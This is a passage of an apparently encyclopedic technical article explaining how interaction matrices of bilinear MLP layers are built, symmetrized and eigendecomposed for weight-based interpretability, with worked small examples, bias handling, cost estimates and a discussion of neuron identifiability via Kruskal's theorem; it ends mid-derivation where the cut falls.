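# Eigendecomposition of quadratic interaction matrices in bilinear MLP layers

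## What a bilinear layer computes

A bilinear layer is a variant of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer that multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element. Any single quantity taken from the output, such as the layer's contribution to the score of one class in an image classifier, is a quadratic function of the input, and one symmetric matrix, called an interaction matrix, describes that function completely. Eigendecomposition of this matrix is a method for working out what the layer computes using only the layer's weights. The eigenvectors are directions in the layer's input space. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the internal computations of neural networks, examine them as candidates for the features to which the layer responds.

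The calculation uses no data, whereas most current work in the field starts from activations, the numbers inside a network while it processes a dataset. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that this approach can describe which features are present but not how the weights form them.

### From MLP layers to gated layers

A layer takes in a list of numbers, the vector x, and outputs another list. Its basic operation is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For a fixed weight vector w, the dot product w·x is positive when x points broadly the same way as w, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they point in broadly opposite ways. A vector used this way, to measure how much of x lies along it, is called a direction. A matrix W is a stack of weight vectors,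 one per row, and Wx is the list of their dot products with x.

A standard MLP layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies an activation function σ to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix P, giving Pσ(Wx). A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; the GELU is a similar but smooth function. Without σ, the layer would just multiply x by the single matrix PW, so it could compute only linear functions. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, MLP layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023).

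Gated linear units (GLUs), which Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2016, have two matrices on the input side instead of one:

P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

Here ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The factor σ(Vx) acts as a gate, since an entry near zero suppresses the matching entry of Wx. The original σ was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) also tried ReLU, GELU and Swish, which give the ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU layers respectively. Swish is defined as Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(βz) for some constant β.

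A bilinear layer is a GLU without the activation function:

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Dauphin and colleagues had already suggested this omission, crediting the idea to 2007 work by Mnih and Hinton. Each neuron, or hidden unit, in the layer computes the product (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are matching rows of W and V. The layer is called "bilinear" because each of the two factors is linear in x. Since both factors contain the same x, the output is quadratic, so doubling the input quadruples the output and flipping the input's sign leaves it unchanged. Some layers also add constants, called biases, to Wx and Vx, which introduce linear and constant terms. The same algebra still applies if one appends a 1 to the input and a column of biases to each matrix. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because doing so did not hurt performance.

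Dropping the activation function hurts performance only slightly, at least in small models. Shazeer compared transformers of equal parameter count and computation, shrinking the hidden layer of the gated variants by a third to offset the additional matrix. The models were trained to fill in missing segments of text. After 524,288 training steps, log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.648 for the bilinear layer, 1.677 for the ReLU layer and 1.633 for GEGLU. Sharkey points out that these models had only about 120 million parameters and that he knew of no test at larger scales. Pearce and colleagues later compared even smaller models, with six layers and roughly 30 million parameters, which they trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. With equal training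 time, the gap shrank to 0.001. It is not known whether the gap would remain small in models of commercial size, and theory offers little guidance because the reasons why GLUs work so well "remain poorly understood", according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

Further training can also convert an existing SwiGLU model to bilinear layers. When β is zero, the Swish function reduces to z/2, so a SwiGLU layer becomes bilinear up to a constant factor. Pearce and colleagues converted the language model TinyLlama-1.1B this way. They tried only one schedule, lowering β to zero over 120 million tokens of text and then training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a comparison run with β unchanged, and the gap was still closing.

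### Why an activation function obscures the weights

Interpretability research mostly assumes that networks represent features as directions. Under this assumption, an input x is a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is the direction of some feature and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A feature might be "the current word is a negation" or "there is a horizontal stroke at the top of the image". The term has no strict definition, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) uses it loosely for any direction in activation space that appears interpretable. Explaining a layer then means describing how the strengths of the input features determine the output.

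How hard this is depends on how the features interact, and Sharkey distinguishes three cases. In a linear layer, the features do not interact, so each makes the same contribution whatever else is present, and the contributions add up. In an additively pairwise nonlinear layer, a feature's contribution depends on the other features, but only through a sum of effects that each involve two features. In a fully nonlinear layer, a feature's contribution depends on all the others jointly and cannot be written as a sum of pairwise effects.

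Standard MLP layers are fully nonlinear, so their outputs generally can't be predicted from the effects of single features and pairs. Suppose a ReLU neuron computes max(0, a₁ + a₂ − a₃), where each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). Alone, the first two features each produce an output of 1 and the third produces 0. The first two together produce 2, the sum of their separate outputs. Either of them together with the third produces 0, which is 1 less than the sum. Adding the single-feature outputs and these pairwise differences predicts 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0 for all three together, but the neuron outputs 1. The difference comes from an interaction among all three features, and when more features are active, there are larger groups to account for.

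Sharkey describes the same obstacle by rewriting the layer. A ReLU layer multiplies Wx by a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. If we could predict that list from the input features, the rest would be ordinary linear algebra, but the only general way to get it is to run the layer on the input, which presupposes the computation we want to explain. In a bilinear layer the multiplying list is Vx, a linear function of the input that we can break down feature by feature. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the contrast geometrically. A ReLU layer divides its input space into flat-sided regions and applies a different linear map, plus a constant, in each, so no single matrix describes its behaviour everywhere. An activation function also makes the neurons a privileged basis, meaning a coordinate system that the architecture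 singles out.

### Only pairs interact

For a bilinear layer the corresponding calculation takes one line. Let the input contain two features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. Multiplying out a neuron's product (w·x)(v·x) gives

a₁²(w·d₁)(v·d₁) + a₁a₂[(w·d₁)(v·d₂) + (w·d₂)(v·d₁)] + a₂²(w·d₂)(v·d₂)

The first and last terms are each feature's interaction with itself, and the middle term is the interaction between the two. The coefficients depend only on dot products between weights and feature directions, so they stay the same whatever else the input contains. If w responds only to the first feature and v only to the second, the output is a multiple of a₁a₂. The neuron then behaves like an AND gate, with a nonzero output only when both features are present.

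A third feature adds its square and its products with the first two features. It never adds a term in a₁a₂a₃, because the neuron multiplies only two factors and each term in the expanded product contains one feature from each. The matrix P only forms weighted sums of neurons, so the layer's outputs also contain only pairwise terms, which makes the whole layer additively pairwise nonlinear in Sharkey's sense.

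This result applies only to a single layer. Feeding the output of one bilinear layer into a second gives products of four features. Even in one layer, the pairs can be numerous. A dictionary of 10,000 features has almost 50 million pairs, and Sharkey expected that analysts would have to concentrate on the largest coefficients.

### The bilinear tensor

The same expansion works with the raw coordinates of the input in place of features. Number the output coordinates k, the neurons h, and the input coordinates i and j. Output coordinate k is then

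yₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, with Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Pₖₕ Wₕᵢ Vₕⱼ

The numbers Bₖᵢⱼ form a three-way array called the bilinear tensor B. Each entry is the weight of one pair of input coordinates in one output coordinate. Sharkey's version leaves out the matrix P, so each of its entries is the product of one weight from W and one from V. The tensor reproduces the layer's output exactly for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

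For a fixed k, the entries Bₖᵢⱼ form a square matrix with one row and one column for each input coordinate. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, replacing both Bₖᵢⱼ and Bₖⱼᵢ with their average does not change the output. This step is called symmetrization, and the resulting matrix is the interaction matrix of output coordinate k.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses the dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with vectors of length 4,096, to calculate that B has about 69 billion entries per layer when written out in full. The three weight matrices that determine those entries hold about 176 million numbers. Because B is so large, in practice one picks a single output direction u, a vector in the layer's output space, and studies only the output's dot product with u. This dot product equals xᵀQx, the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j, where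 Q is a symmetric 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

### Eigenvectors and the spectral theorem

A matrix with 17 million entries is still not something a person can read. Two notions from linear algebra make it manageable.

The first is rank. A rank-one matrix is a multiplication table of two nonzero vectors w and v, with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it. A large matrix of low rank can therefore be described with far fewer numbers than it has entries.

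The second is the eigenvector. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually moves it off the line through the origin that it lies on. An eigenvector of Q is a nonzero vector v that stays on its line, so Qv = λv. The number λ, called the eigenvalue, is the factor by which Q scales v, and it is negative if Q reverses v. (Papers on the method use v both for an eigenvector and for a row of V, which are different things.) Some matrices have no real eigenvectors. For example, a quarter-turn of the plane moves every nonzero vector off its line.

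Symmetric matrices are free of this problem, and the spectral theorem says so precisely. A symmetric matrix of real numbers with d rows and columns has d eigenvectors of length one, all perpendicular to each other, and their eigenvalues are all real. It follows that Q is the sum of the rank-one matrices λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and that the output along u is

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)²

Each term in the eigendecomposition involves only one direction, whereas in the original coordinates every input could interact with every other. The output is the sum of these terms, each of which is the squared dot product of the input with an eigenvector, multiplied by that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

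For example, the two-input output 2x₁x₂ has a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the eigendecomposition rewrites the product as a difference of two squares: 2x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)².

### Origins of the method

The mathematics is old, but its use on neural network weights in this form dates from 2023 and 2024. Sharkey's note responded to an earlier framework for transformer circuits, which had left out MLP layers for lack of a way to express them in linear terms. The bilinear tensor let Sharkey write down a one-layer transformer including its MLP. The note reported no experiments. It suggested several ways to analyse the tensor, including a higher-order relative of the singular value decomposition, but not taking eigenvectors for a chosen output direction. Pearce and colleagues added that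 step in their 2024 workshop paper and tried it on classifiers of handwritten digits and a one-layer language model. The fuller paper, which added Oramas and Sharkey as authors, appeared at ICLR in 2025. It extended the tests to language models of up to 335 million parameters and took output directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

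Later work has mostly changed what is analyzed. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) alters the layer, while *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses the quadratic algebra in an autoencoder for a language model's activations rather than in the model itself.

Deployed language models still mostly use other gated layers. Tarasov and colleagues describe gated variants with an activation function as the default, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. The eigendecomposition therefore requires a model trained with bilinear layers from the start or fine-tuned to use them.

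## Turning one output direction into a symmetric matrix

Given an output direction u, the layer's weights determine a single symmetric matrix Q. Computing Q takes one matrix product and one averaging step.

A layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand. Its input matrices, with each inner bracket standing for one row, are

W = [[1, 1], [1, 0]] and V = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

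The first neuron therefore computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₂) and the second computes x₁x₂. The matrix P is the identity, so the layer outputs the two neurons' values. With u = (1, 2), the quantity to explain is the first neuron's value plus twice the second's.

### Collecting the neurons into one matrix

The output along u is the dot product of u with P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)). Moving P to the other side of a dot product transposes it, so the same number is the dot product of p = Pᵀu with (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). The vector p has one entry per neuron, and pₕ is the weight of neuron h in the output along u. Writing wₕ and vₕ for row h of W and V,

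u·y = Σₕ pₕ (wₕ·x)(vₕ·x)

Since wₕ·x is the same number as xᵀwₕ, each product (wₕ·x)(vₕ·x) equals xᵀ(wₕvₕᵀ)x, with a rank-one matrix in the middle. Adding up the neurons gives

u·y = xᵀMx, with M = Σₕ pₕ wₕvₕᵀ = Wᵀ diag(p) V

Here diag(p) is the square matrix with the entries of p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying V on the left by diag(p) scales row h of V by pₕ.

In the small layer P is the identity, so p = u = (1, 2). The first neuron contributes [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and the second contributes twice [[0, 1], [0, 0]], so

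M = [[1, 3], [1, 1]]

Multiplying out xᵀMx gives x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ + x₂², or x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂².

Papers use different names for these matrices. Pearce and colleagues use "interaction matrix" for both a single neuron's wₕvₕᵀ and the weighted sum. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* uses the term only for the single-neuron matrix and calls the weighted sum a "task-specific interaction operator".

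### Removing the part that has no effect

M is not symmetric, since its top-right entry is 3 and its bottom-left entry is 1. This asymmetry depends only on which weights are in W and which are in V. If we swap the second neuron's two rows, so that its row in W selects x₂ and its row in V selects x₁, the neuron still computes x₁x₂, but M becomes [[1, 1], [3, 1]].

Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (M − Mᵀ)/2, which changes sign when transposed. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the output. To see this, note that xᵀAx is a single number, so transposing it changes nothing:

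xᵀAx = (xᵀAx)ᵀ = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx

Only zero equals its own negative.

For the small layer, A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, −x₁). This is a quarter-turn of the plane. It makes every vector perpendicular to its original position, and the dot product of the two is zero. What remains is the interaction matrix

Q = (M + Mᵀ)/2 = [[1, 2], [2, 1]]

which splits the coefficient 4 of x₁x₂ evenly between the two corners.

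According to *Structural Disentanglement*, the antisymmetric part does not affect optimization either. This is true when gradient descent updates the entries of M directly, because the gradient of xᵀMx with respect to M is the symmetric matrix xxᵀ. But ordinary training updates W and V, and the gradient of each depends on the other's current value, so two layers with the same Q can still train differently.

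### Only one symmetric matrix fits

Many matrices M give the same output, but only one of them is symmetric. The proof uses a device known as polarisation, which recovers a matrix from the values of its quadratic form. Write f(x) for the output along u, and let S be any symmetric matrix with f(x) = xᵀSx for every x. Then, for any two inputs x and z,

f(x + z) − f(x) − f(z) = xᵀSz + zᵀSx = 2xᵀSz

The last step needs S to be symmetric. Now let x be eᵢ, the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let z be eⱼ. The product eᵢᵀSeⱼ picks out a single entry of S, so

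Sᵢⱼ = [f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ)]/2

The right-hand side contains only outputs of the layer, so any two symmetric matrices that give the same outputs are equal. For the small layer, f(1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 1) = 6, so the off-diagonal entry is (6 − 1 − 1)/2 = 2, as in Q.

The result is standard for quadratic forms in general and appears in a Stanford lecture on linear dynamical systems. For interpretability, it means that any two sets of weights that compute the same function give the same Q. Someone without access to the weights could therefore recover Q exactly by running the layer on d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen inputs, where d is the length of the input vector (131,328 inputs for d = 512).

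*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correspondence to compare whole networks. The correspondence also holds for products of more than two factors. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, so comparing the weights entry by entry is unreliable. The paper's similarity score compares the symmetric parts of the weight tensors, and it reaches 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

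### Why the eigenvectors must come from Q

Because the antisymmetric part of M always evaluates to zero, we can replace M with Q, but this does not make M itself symmetric, and the two matrices can have quite different eigenvectors. Some accounts skip the averaging step and describe the original matrix as symmetric. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* concludes that the matrix is symmetric because its antisymmetric part evaluates to zero. *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web page by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) that summarizes their method, attributes the symmetry to the structure of the layer.

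In the small layer, the eigenvalues of M are 1 + √3 and 1 − √3, about 2.73 and −0.73. The eigenvectors lie along (√3, 1) and (√3, −1), which meet at 60 degrees. The eigenvalues of Q are 3 and −1, with perpendicular eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. We can check these directly, since multiplying (1, 1) by Q gives (3, 3) and multiplying (1, −1) gives (−1, 1). The output along u is then

3((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

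For the input x = (2, 1), the first neuron computes 3 × 3 = 9. The second computes 2 × 1 = 2, and its weight of 2 in p makes its contribution 4. The table compares these contributions with the terms λ(v·x)² from each set of unit eigenvectors.

| Way of splitting the output | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Eigenvectors of Q | 13.5 | −0.5 | 13 |
| Eigenvectors of M | 13.61 | −1.11 | 12.5 |

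The neuron terms and the terms from the eigenvectors of Q both sum to 13, but the individual terms differ. One eigenvector term is negative, even though both neurons contribute positive amounts. The eigenvectors of M give the wrong total because the formula requires perpendicular eigenvectors, and those of M are not perpendicular.

The error can be much larger. With u = (0, 1), which selects only the second neuron, M is [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Its only eigenvalue is zero, so the formula gives zero for every input, whereas the neuron computes x₁x₂. Symmetrizing M gives [[0, ½], [½, 0]], which has eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the formula then gives x₁x₂.

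Symmetry guarantees perpendicular eigenvectors because it lets Q move from one side of a dot product to the other. If v₁ and v₂ are eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, then

λ₁(v₁·v₂) = (Qv₁)·v₂ = v₁·(Qv₂) = λ₂(v₁·v₂)

When the eigenvalues differ, this requires v₁·v₂ = 0. Boyd and Lall use a similar argument in *Symmetric matrices and quadratic forms* to show that the eigenvalues are real. They let v have complex entries and evaluate the product of its complex conjugate with Qv in two ways. One gives λ times a positive number and the other gives the complex conjugate of λ times the same number, so λ must be real.

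Skipping the averaging step can also cause a silent error in code. The standard NumPy and PyTorch routine for symmetric matrices, `eigh`, reads only the lower triangle by default and does not check that the upper one matches. Given M, it would treat the matrix as [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and return the eigenvalues 2 and 0. The prediction for x = (2, 1) would then be 9 instead of 13.

### Layers with biases

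If a bilinear layer has biases, its hidden values are (Wx + b₁) ⊙ (Vx + b₂). The output along u then has three parts, which Pearce and colleagues call interaction, linear and constant:

u·y = xᵀQx + ℓ·x + k

where ℓ = Wᵀ(p ⊙ b₂) + Vᵀ(p ⊙ b₁) and k = Σₕ pₕb₁ₕb₂ₕ. The linear part arises because each bias multiplies the other side's reading of the input. In a standard layer with biases on its output side only, by contrast, the bias would add just a constant.

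The augmentation described earlier brings all three parts into one matrix. With x′ = (x, 1), the weight matrices become

W′ = [W b₁] and V′ = [V b₂]

Now W′x′ = Wx + b₁ and V′x′ = Vx + b₂, so the derivation above applies unchanged. The formula in the ICLR paper by Pearce and colleagues contains a misprint at this point: it has b₂ in both augmented matrices, where the first should have b₁. The resulting symmetric matrix has one more row and column than Q:

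Q′ = [[Q, ℓ/2], [ℓᵀ/2, k]]

Suppose the small layer has biases b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (2, 0). The first neuron becomes (x₁ + x₂ + 1)(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and the second stays the same, so the output along u is

x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂² + 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 2

For x = (2, 1) this equals 24. The misprinted formula would give 29. The augmented matrix is

Q′ = [[1, 2, 1.5], [2, 1, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5, 2]]

and its eigenvalues are about 4.68, 0.32 and −1. The eigenvector for 4.68 is roughly (0.55, 0.55, 0.62), so its term is 4.68(0.55x₁ + 0.55x₂ + 0.62)². The last entry acts as an offset inside the square.

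These offsets make the eigenvectors harder to read. The eigenvector for 0.32 is roughly (0.44, 0.44, −0.78). It is perpendicular to the first eigenvector, but their first two entries, which multiply the actual input, form parallel vectors. The decomposition also depends on the arbitrary choice of 1 as the appended number. Appending a 2 and halving the biases leaves the function unchanged but lowers the largest eigenvalue from 4.68 to 3.39. An analyst can avoid both complications by decomposing Q alone and reporting ℓ and k separately, but then the explanation no longer consists only of squares.

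Without biases, a bilinear layer always outputs zero for a zero input and must approximate any linear relation with squares. Pearce and colleagues could leave biases out of most of their models, but biases helped greatly on a toy task that required comparing a similarity score with a learned threshold. They also caution that training often fails to use the biases and relies instead on quadratic regularities in the data. The documentation page *Bilinear*, which describes code for analysing these layers, places the constant coordinate first because it is often the most important.

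### The procedure and its cost

The whole calculation for one output direction is short:

1. If the layer has biases, append them to W and V as extra columns and append a 1 to the input.
2. Compute p = Pᵀu.
3. Multiply row h of V by pₕ for every h, then multiply the result on the left by Wᵀ to get M.
4. Average M with its transpose to get Q.
5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Q with a routine for symmetric matrices, and sort them by absolute eigenvalue.
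6. Run the layer on a few random inputs and check that its output along u matches the sum of the terms λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

The check in step 6 is worth the small effort because it would expose a missing symmetrization or a misplaced bias. It needs no training data, because the two sides should agree for every input up to rounding error.

With d inputs and m neurons, building M in step 3 takes about md² multiplications, and the eigendecomposition takes on the order of d³ operations. In the six-layer TinyStories model of Pearce and colleagues, d is 512 and m is 2,048, so building M takes about 537 million multiplications. The eigendecomposition takes some constant multiple of 134 million operations, so neither step dominates by much. Each further output direction requires its own matrix and eigendecomposition.

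The procedure never stores the full bilinear tensor B. The code described in *Bilinear* also keeps the tensor as its three factors, W, V and P, a form called a canonical or CP decomposition.

For some purposes even Q is unnecessary. Multiplying it by a vector z requires only the original weights:

Qz = ½[Wᵀ(p ⊙ Vz) + Vᵀ(p ⊙ Wz)]

Iterative methods can find the few eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues from repeated products of this kind. A similar saving is possible when comparing many output directions. The inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the neuron matrices wₕvₕᵀ and w_gv_gᵀ, it equals (wₕ·w_g)(vₕ·v_g). *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* uses this identity to evaluate its training loss without building any array of d² products.

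Matrices for related directions are also easy to combine, because Q is linear in u. For example, to study what separates the scores of two digits, Pearce and colleagues subtract one digit's matrix from the other's and decompose the difference. Eigenvectors generally cannot be combined this way. The small layer is an exception because its two neurons have symmetric matrices with the same eigenvectors. For u = (1, 2), the eigenvalues therefore also add up, giving 2 + 2 × ½ = 3 and 0 − 2 × ½ = −1. In a trained layer, the matrices for different directions rarely share eigenvectors, so the analyst has to decompose each combination separately.

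## Why individual neurons lose their special status

The activation function of a ReLU layer makes its neurons a privileged basis, which gives researchers a reason to study them one at a time. In a bilinear layer, the interaction matrix Q for an output direction is a weighted sum over all the neurons, and very different sets of neurons can produce the same sum. However, considering many output directions together can narrow down the possible sets of neurons much further.

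### The privileged basis of a ReLU layer

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains the idea with a network that has no activation function and computes W₂W₁x. If we multiply the hidden vector W₁x by any rotation matrix R, the next layer can undo the rotation, because W₂R⁻¹RW₁x = W₂W₁x. Every rotated set of hidden coordinates works equally well, so a single neuron carries little information.

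A ReLU between the two matrices removes this freedom. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before activation, which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we first rotate by 45 degrees, the values become (√2, 0). The ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotated network computes a different function.

*Relative Representations* (2024) reviews a result showing that, in ReLU, GELU and sigmoid layers, a later linear map can compensate for an invertible linear change to the hidden values only if the change just reorders and rescales them. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that the scale factors must also be positive for ReLU.

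Some evidence suggests that this matters for interpretation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) rotated the hidden representations of image classifiers, with and without an activation function at that point, and measured what fraction of units were interpretable. It concluded that the usual focus on individual neurons is justifiable only for layers with certain activation functions. Even in those layers, a privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron has one understandable meaning. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* found that the choice of basis matters but that no single basis is necessary for a given accuracy.

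### One output direction does not identify the neurons

The output of a bilinear layer along u is the sum of pₕ(wₕ·x)(vₕ·x) over the neurons, which is the dot product of Wx and diag(p)Vx. Applying any rotation R to both vectors leaves their dot product unchanged, so we can replace W with RW and diag(p)V with R diag(p)V and get different neurons with the same output along u.

In the worked layer with u = (1, 2), rotating by 45 degrees gives two neurons that compute ½x₂(x₁ − x₂) and ½(2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂). Their sum is still x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂². The same output also has tidier forms:

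| Construction | Output along u |
|---|---|
| The two original neurons | (x₁ + x₂)² + 2x₁x₂ |
| Two squares, from the eigenvectors | 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)² |
| One neuron | (x₁ + (2 + √3)x₂)(x₁ + (2 − √3)x₂) |

All three have the matrix Q = [[1, 2], [2, 1]], so Q doesn't determine which one the layer used, or even how many neurons it had.

The one-neuron form comes from the identity a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), which merges a positive and a negative eigenvector term into one product. Pairing terms this way also produces a given Q with the fewest possible neurons. A single neuron's symmetrized matrix, ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), has eigenvalues ½(w·v ± |w||v|) and otherwise zeros, so it has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. A sum of matrices has no more positive eigenvalues than its terms have in total, and the same holds for negative ones. A matrix with r positive and s negative eigenvalues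 therefore needs at least max(r, s) neurons, and pairing the terms achieves this number. In the six-layer TinyStories model of Pearce and colleagues, each layer has 2,048 neurons, but 512 or fewer could exactly reproduce its output along any one direction.

This ambiguity applies to matrices in general. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) points out that splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces is unique only if the matrix has rank one or if one imposes a strong condition, such as requiring the pieces to be orthogonal. The eigendecomposition requires orthogonal pieces, so it is unique except when eigenvalues repeat. But the analyst imposes this condition, and nothing in the layer's architecture requires the neurons, or the features they respond to, to be orthogonal.

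### Weight changes that preserve every output

The rewritings above preserve the output along one direction and generally change it along others. Three kinds of weight change preserve all the outputs of any bilinear layer:

- reordering the neurons, by moving the rows of W and V and the columns of P together;
- swapping the two weight vectors w and v of any neuron, since the order of multiplication does not matter;
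- multiplying w by a nonzero number α and v by a nonzero number β, and dividing the neuron's column of P by αβ.

The scale factors can be negative, unlike in a ReLU layer. But none of these changes mixes one neuron with another, which limits how far the neurons lose their special status.

In their 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues object to activation functions partly because a privileged basis makes it hard to work with linear combinations of neurons. Sharkey remarks that linear transformations do not imply a privileged basis. This is true of Wx and Vx separately, but the layer then multiplies them entry by entry, and that product depends on the basis. For the input x = (2, 1), the layer in the worked example has Wx = (3, 2) and Vx = (3, 1), so its hidden values are (9, 2). If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees before multiplying, the hidden values become (1, 10), and rotating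 these back gives about (7.8, 6.4) instead of (9, 2).

Reordering and rescaling the neurons are the only changes of hidden coordinates that always work, just as for ReLU. To see why, let a = Wx and b = Vx, and suppose we multiply a by a matrix A and b by a matrix C before taking the element-wise product. Each new neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries of a times a weighted sum of the entries of b. A later linear map can compensate for arbitrary a and b only if this product contains no cross terms, such as a₁b₂, which the original neurons never compute. Each row of A and the matching row of C must therefore have a single nonzero entry, in the same position.

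Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the element-wise product as fixing a gauge, which in physics means choosing internal coordinates when the choice doesn't affect the result. The neurons are therefore still a privileged basis for the hidden activations, but the quadratic function along one output direction has no privileged basis.

Training can also favour particular coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines the vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to. Its individual coordinates have special significance in practice, although in theory they should not. The paper tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which normalizes updates separately for each dimension. Adam could have a similar effect on W and V, making a trained bilinear layer's neurons differ systematically from arbitrary mixtures of those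 neurons.

### When the whole layer identifies its neurons

For all output directions together, the relevant object is the bilinear tensor B. Let cₕ be column h of P, which holds neuron h's weight in each output. Then

B = Σₕ cₕ ⊗ wₕ ⊗ vₕ

where ⊗ forms every product of one entry from each vector. Each neuron contributes a rank-one piece, and writing a tensor as a sum of such pieces is a CP decomposition. Unlike the matrix version, a CP decomposition can be unique without any requirement of perpendicularity.

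The best-known condition for uniqueness is due to Joseph Kruskal. It uses the Kruskal rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number k such that every k of the vectors are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others). For m neurons, the theorem as stated in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) requires

k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2m + 2

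where the three Kruskal ranks are those of the vectors cₕ, wₕ and vₕ. If this holds, the rank-one pieces are unique apart from their order. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) adds that uniqueness is impossible unless all three Kruskal ranks are at least 2. With one output direction, each cₕ shrinks to a single number, so k_P is at most 1 and the condition fails, as the rewritings of the worked layer illustrate.

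Some small models could satisfy the inequality. The digit classifier in the workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues has 300 neurons, an input of length 300 and ten class scores. If its weight vectors are as independent as their lengths allow, the left side is 10 + 300 + 300 = 610 and the right side is 602. The language model in the same paper has 3,072 neurons and vectors of length 1,024, so the left side is at most 3,072 while the right side is 6,146. When all the vectors have length d, Kruskal's condition can hold for at most 1.5d − 1 neurons, and language models usually have several times d neurons. Their decompositions may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) stresses.

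A more basic obstacle is that Kruskal's theorem, applied to B, concerns the stored weights, whereas the layer's outputs determine only the symmetrized tensor. In the worked layer, all three Kruskal ranks are 2, so the inequality holds (6 ≥ 6) and B has only one CP decomposition. Yet we can replace the first neuron, (x₁ + x₂)², with (x₁ − x₂)² and change P to [[1, 4], [0, 1]] without changing either output for any input, because (x₁ − x₂)² + 4x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)². The replacement changes B but leaves the symmetrized tensor the same.

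To identify neurons from the function, we would need a uniqueness result for the symmetrized tensor, in which neuron h contributes cₕ ⊗ ½(wₕvₕᵀ + vₕwₕᵀ). If wₕ and vₕ are parallel for every neuron, each neuron computes a multiple of a square and its contribution still has rank one. These partially symmetric decompositions are called INDSCAL. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) shows that conditions guaranteeing ordinary CP uniqueness also guarantee uniqueness here. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (2014) relaxes earlier bounds for generic tensors, meaning all but a negligible set. Trained weights might fall in that set.

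Most neurons have non-parallel w and v, however, so their symmetrized matrices have rank two. We can split each one into squares,

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

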